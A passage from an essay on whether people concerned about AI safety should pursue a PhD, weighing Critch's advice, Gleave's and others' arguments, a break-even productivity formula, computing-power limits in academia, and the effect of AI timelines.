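Critch returned to the subject in 2018, in an email that a correspondent published on LessWrong with his permission. He worried about the common advice that people who care about AI safety should go into general AI research so that they will be around to help make AI safe. He feared they would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies and university departments would then fill with concerned people, and everyone would assume somebody was dealing with the problem.

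Critch had seen this happen in other fields. He describes environmentalists who study the roots of a fairly arbitrary tree species and tell themselves they are working on climate change. When he asks how the work will help, they give him a long chain of maybes. He contrasts them with climate scientists who have estimated their chances of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the atmosphere. Critch is happy for society to pay for research on tree roots, as long as nobody counts it as preventing climate change.

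Critch gives different advice to someone who is worried about AI and considering a research career. They should get into a good graduate school for AI and learn whatever helps them understand safety, whether or not their results are useful to anyone else. Once they know enough to contribute, they should choose projects for their effect on the field. He makes an exception for very junior researchers, who can use general AI research to build skills for later, and refers to "Leveraging Academia" on this point.

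This gives the student's research a larger role than it had in the 2015 essay, where a thesis on a popular topic could bring useful contacts while the student learned about the important subject in the evenings. In the email, Critch treats the research as part of the learning and thinks that is enough to justify it.

At least one later guide for doctoral students in AI safety repeats, almost word for word, Critch's warning against rationalizing early work. Its compiler took most of the advice from other people without attribution, so readers may follow Critch's advice without knowing it is his.

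Critch also wrote that new researchers should spend more time in "consume" mode than in "produce" mode. One commenter objected that people learn research by doing it, and had known students who could absorb huge amounts of material but were completely lost when they had to find a problem nobody had written about. Critch had partly anticipated this, since he begins with "Learn by doing" and says that students can learn by producing things of little value to others. The objection is still a useful warning to anyone who might take his advice as a reason to spend three years only reading.

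Another commenter doubted that people can separate safety research from general AI research as neatly as Critch implies. For example, machine learning that needs less data looks like ordinary AI progress, but it might also make human values easier to teach to a system, because nobody would need to assemble an enormous set of examples. A student working on this could sincerely and correctly believe that it helps with safety. Critch's test still seems useful, because the student should be able to explain how the work would help.

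The same year, Critch gave some people advice that seems to favor a path other than graduate school. In *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, Raemon (2018) reports asking him what people who wanted to donate to AI safety should do. Critch replied that anyone with three years of savings should quit their job, study the AI landscape full-time and work out how to help.

Raemon limits this advice to people who have enough savings for three comfortable years, can already direct their own study towards vague goals, and aren't in the middle of something comparably important. The studying might take only six months to two years. Its aim is to understand what is happening in AI, which doesn't require becoming an AI researcher.

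The two pieces of advice are compatible because they are for people in different situations. Someone with savings can pay for the free time that a doctoral student gets from a university. Critch told people who were already students to take advantage of having a life organized around thinking. He also thought that major donors should pay for more people to study in this way, but that it was expensive and donors would struggle to tell whom to back. A PhD program addresses both problems because the university chooses the students and pays them. In return, students usually have to write a thesis and spend about five years in the program.

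### How much a PhD has to add

A student could have spent the years of a PhD working directly on the problem. 80,000 Hours estimated this loss by assuming that the value of a year's work falls by 8% for each year it is delayed, because work on urgent problems accomplishes more if people do it early. It considered someone who takes eight years over a PhD, finishes at 33 and retires at 70. To make up for the delay, this person would have to be more than twice as productive in every remaining year as they would have been without the PhD.

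The calculation needs three quantities:

- V is the value of a stretch of working time after discounting.
- f is the value of a year spent on the PhD, as a fraction of a year of direct work.
- m is how many times more productive the PhD makes the person afterwards.

Someone who skips the PhD produces V(whole career). Someone who does one produces f × V(PhD) during it and m × V(after PhD) later. The two totals are equal when

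m = [V(whole career) − f × V(PhD)] / V(after PhD)

If each year's work is worth 8% less than the previous year's, the 45 years from age 25 to 70 are worth about 12.2 years of work done now. The first eight years account for about half of that. If the PhD years produce nothing of value, m must therefore be about 2, close to the figure 80,000 Hours gives. (Dividing by 1.08 each year, another common way to discount, gives 1.9.) If a PhD year is half as valuable as a year of direct work, m falls to about 1.5.

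The table applies the same formula to other cases. The last two rows are simple examples in which only work in the near future counts.

| Case | m needed if f = 0 | m needed if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-year PhD, career to 70, 8% discount | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6-year PhD, career to 70, 8% discount | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6-year PhD, only the next 10 years count, no discount | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 6-year PhD, only the next 7 years count, no discount | 7 | 4 |

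The second row is fairer to Critch than the first, because students in the fields he recommends typically finish less than eight years after entering the program.

Much of Critch's 2015 advice works by raising f. A student who helps found a useful nonprofit while enrolled has already done some good by graduation, so the PhD needs to add less afterwards. His advice about teaching and seminars works mainly by raising m. The advice in his 2018 email depends even more on m, because he says a student's first results will probably be of little value to anyone else.

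People can easily overestimate m by comparing a PhD graduate with the same person at 25. The graduate is usually far more capable, but someone who took a job at 25 would also have learned a great deal by 31.

People may underestimate f, on the other hand, if they assume the alternative is a job at a leading AI safety organization. An applicant who can't get such a job should compare the PhD with what they would do instead. If that is a job unrelated to AI safety, a year of the PhD could easily be worth more than a year of the job, which would put f above 1. The PhD can then be the better choice even if it doesn't make them more productive later.

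### Companies, fellowships and mentors

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by the former doctoral student in Germany, gives reasons to expect a low f. Researchers inside an AI company hear about safety problems as they arise and can put their solutions to use. Academics often have to guess which problems are important, and may spend years on one that matters to nobody outside the university.

The former student also doubts that a PhD raises m as much as people hope. People learn fastest when they find out quickly whether something worked, but a doctoral project can take months or years. The student may see a supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert on the topic. At a company or nonprofit, a new researcher usually talks to a manager more often and has a team to learn from. The former student acknowledges that having a great mentor matters more than any of this.

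In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave argues for the PhD because it gives students feedback from a mentor. Testing a research idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often see at once that it is unpromising. A student who proposes an idea every week can get 26 judgments in the six months it takes to test one. Independent researchers usually have no such mentor. Research engineers in companies may have one, but they often carry out other people's ideas and get little practice at choosing their own.

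The two writers disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest, because they are describing different PhDs. Gleave describes a top department with a professor who has time to talk, while the former student describes a lonelier and less supervised experience. Gleave himself thinks that an engineering job at a top AI safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked program where nobody works on safety.

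Gleave admits that even a good PhD teaches students little about judging whether a result would matter for safety. He suggests making up for this with safety workshops, internships, or time at one of the field's hubs. He also recommends that students begin with other people's projects, even ones unrelated to safety, and move to their own ideas after a year or two. Critch recommends a similar order in his email.

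The former student accepts that a PhD can be the best choice for people who can't get a job in AI safety. It may even have an advantage over such a job, because a safety organization that rejects one applicant will hire someone else who cares about safety, whereas a doctoral place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety. The former student also thinks more people should quit their PhDs. Before starting, the former student had promised to reconsider later, and by then they were unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in their work.

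A commenter under the post, who was also advertising a doctoral program at Lancaster University, replied that people who want to do research should do a PhD if they can get one. The commenter said that a PhD is the easiest way for someone without a doctorate to get research funding, and that students can still choose their topics strategically and attend fellowships and training events. But the commenter recommended working in a normal job first, to find out whether one wants to do research or just doesn't want to leave university.

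Fellowships such as MATS now offer some of what Critch went to graduate school for. They are much shorter than a PhD and deal directly with safety, so people can use them to find out whether they like the work before committing to a PhD. But they don't provide several years of pay. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* describes many people who have just finished MATS or a similar program without a good plan for what to do next. It recommends a PhD to them partly because grants for independent research have become harder to get and can't be relied on for long.

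One commenter on Gleave's post praised MATS but called it tiny, and thought only academia could train good researchers in large numbers over the next few years. Fellowships and PhDs therefore work better in sequence than as alternatives. Someone can try a fellowship first, then use the research and the mentor's recommendation in a PhD application.

### Access to computing power

Critch had no reason to discuss computing power in 2015. As Transformer points out, less than a decade ago a researcher could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, which an academic could afford. Universities now can't train models like those of the leading companies, and their researchers often can't examine those models' inner workings.

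A reader of *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* asked whether limited computing power rules out academic work on the most advanced models. The former student called the limit a "medium-sized deal". Academics can show that an idea works on a small model, but then someone with more computing power has to like it enough to try it on a large one. Working on benchmarks, trying to make models misbehave, and studying the internals of smaller models take less computing power. Small amounts of further training on advanced models can also be affordable. Even so, the former student regularly gave up on experiments because they didn't think they had enough computing power.

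This matters least in the fields Critch recommended, because theorems about AI systems and philosophical arguments don't require graphics processors. But for a student who wants to run experiments on the largest models, f may be quite low at a university, even with an excellent advisor.

### Short timelines

The last two rows of the table show how much the answer depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed human abilities in all areas. Gleave thinks becoming a research lead typically takes about five years. He finds that path unattractive if AI will transform the world within five years, but much more attractive if the transformation will take ten, because the graduate would then have about five years to contribute.

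Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in his March 2023 post *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that the decision should rest mainly on factors other than timelines. He used the prediction site Metaculus's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in every field, would arrive. The median forecast was July 2027, but forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, when a six-year PhD begun in early 2023 would end.

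Metaculus gave a 9% chance that AGI by its definition already existed, so Lawsen divided 41% by the remaining 91% and got 45%. Even if all work became useless once AGI arrived, which he thought very unlikely, a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value. A PhD that made someone a little more than twice as productive would then be worth the delay.

Lawsen thought the real cost was lower, because doctoral students also do useful research. He compared a PhD to an entry-level research job, although American students may spend the first year or two mostly in classes. One of his examples was a recent paper by Collin Burns, then a second-year PhD student. In the formula, f is well above zero for such students. Lawsen also thought suitability for a particular PhD varies so much between people that it usually matters more than timelines.

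A commenter replied that timelines had become shorter, so fewer people should do PhDs. If timelines shorten, everyone needs a somewhat larger benefit to justify a PhD, but someone unusually well suited to research may still benefit enough.

By 2026 some career advice had become much more urgent. That summer, one writer on AI policy careers thought AI systems would probably be able to automate AI research within about four years, with roughly a 10% chance of this happening within one. On those assumptions, a six-year PhD "before you do anything useful" seemed "insane" to the writer, who had seen many motivated people become leading experts on a narrow policy question within 12 months, because many questions were so new that nobody had much of a head start. This argument is more convincing for policy than for technical research, where beginners may have years of mathematics and programming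 to learn.

If only the next four years count, a six-year PhD ends too late to improve any work that matters, so m is irrelevant. Enrolling then makes sense only if a university is the best place to work during those four years. But nobody can be sure of the date. Suppose the student is equally likely to have only those four years or a full career to 70, still with the 8% discount. The break-even m for a six-year PhD is then about 2.2 if f is zero and 1.6 if f is half. These values are higher than for a guaranteed full career, but far lower than for a plan that assumes exactly seven years.

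AI also changes what students can do during a PhD. *PhD Resources*, a 2026 guide, tells doctoral students to use AI aggressively for coding and other research work, and warns that small improvements on benchmarks are no longer enough. A student with good AI tools may produce more useful work while enrolled, which raises f. But if the same tools soon do most of what the student spent five years learning, m will be lower than past graduates' careers suggest. Students who expect this have a reason to practise choosing research problems and spend less time on skills that AI is taking over.

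Applying is a much smaller commitment than enrolling. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* estimates that applications take a few days to a few weeks of full-time work, plus about $80 per program. Someone who applies in December 2026 would typically start around September 2027, and can turn down the offer if a better opportunity comes up or their view of AI timelines changes. They can also leave after starting, though this may upset the advisor and make professors warier of students interested in safety. A student who expects to leave early should also start useful work early, because two years spent on courses would provide little of what Critch promised.
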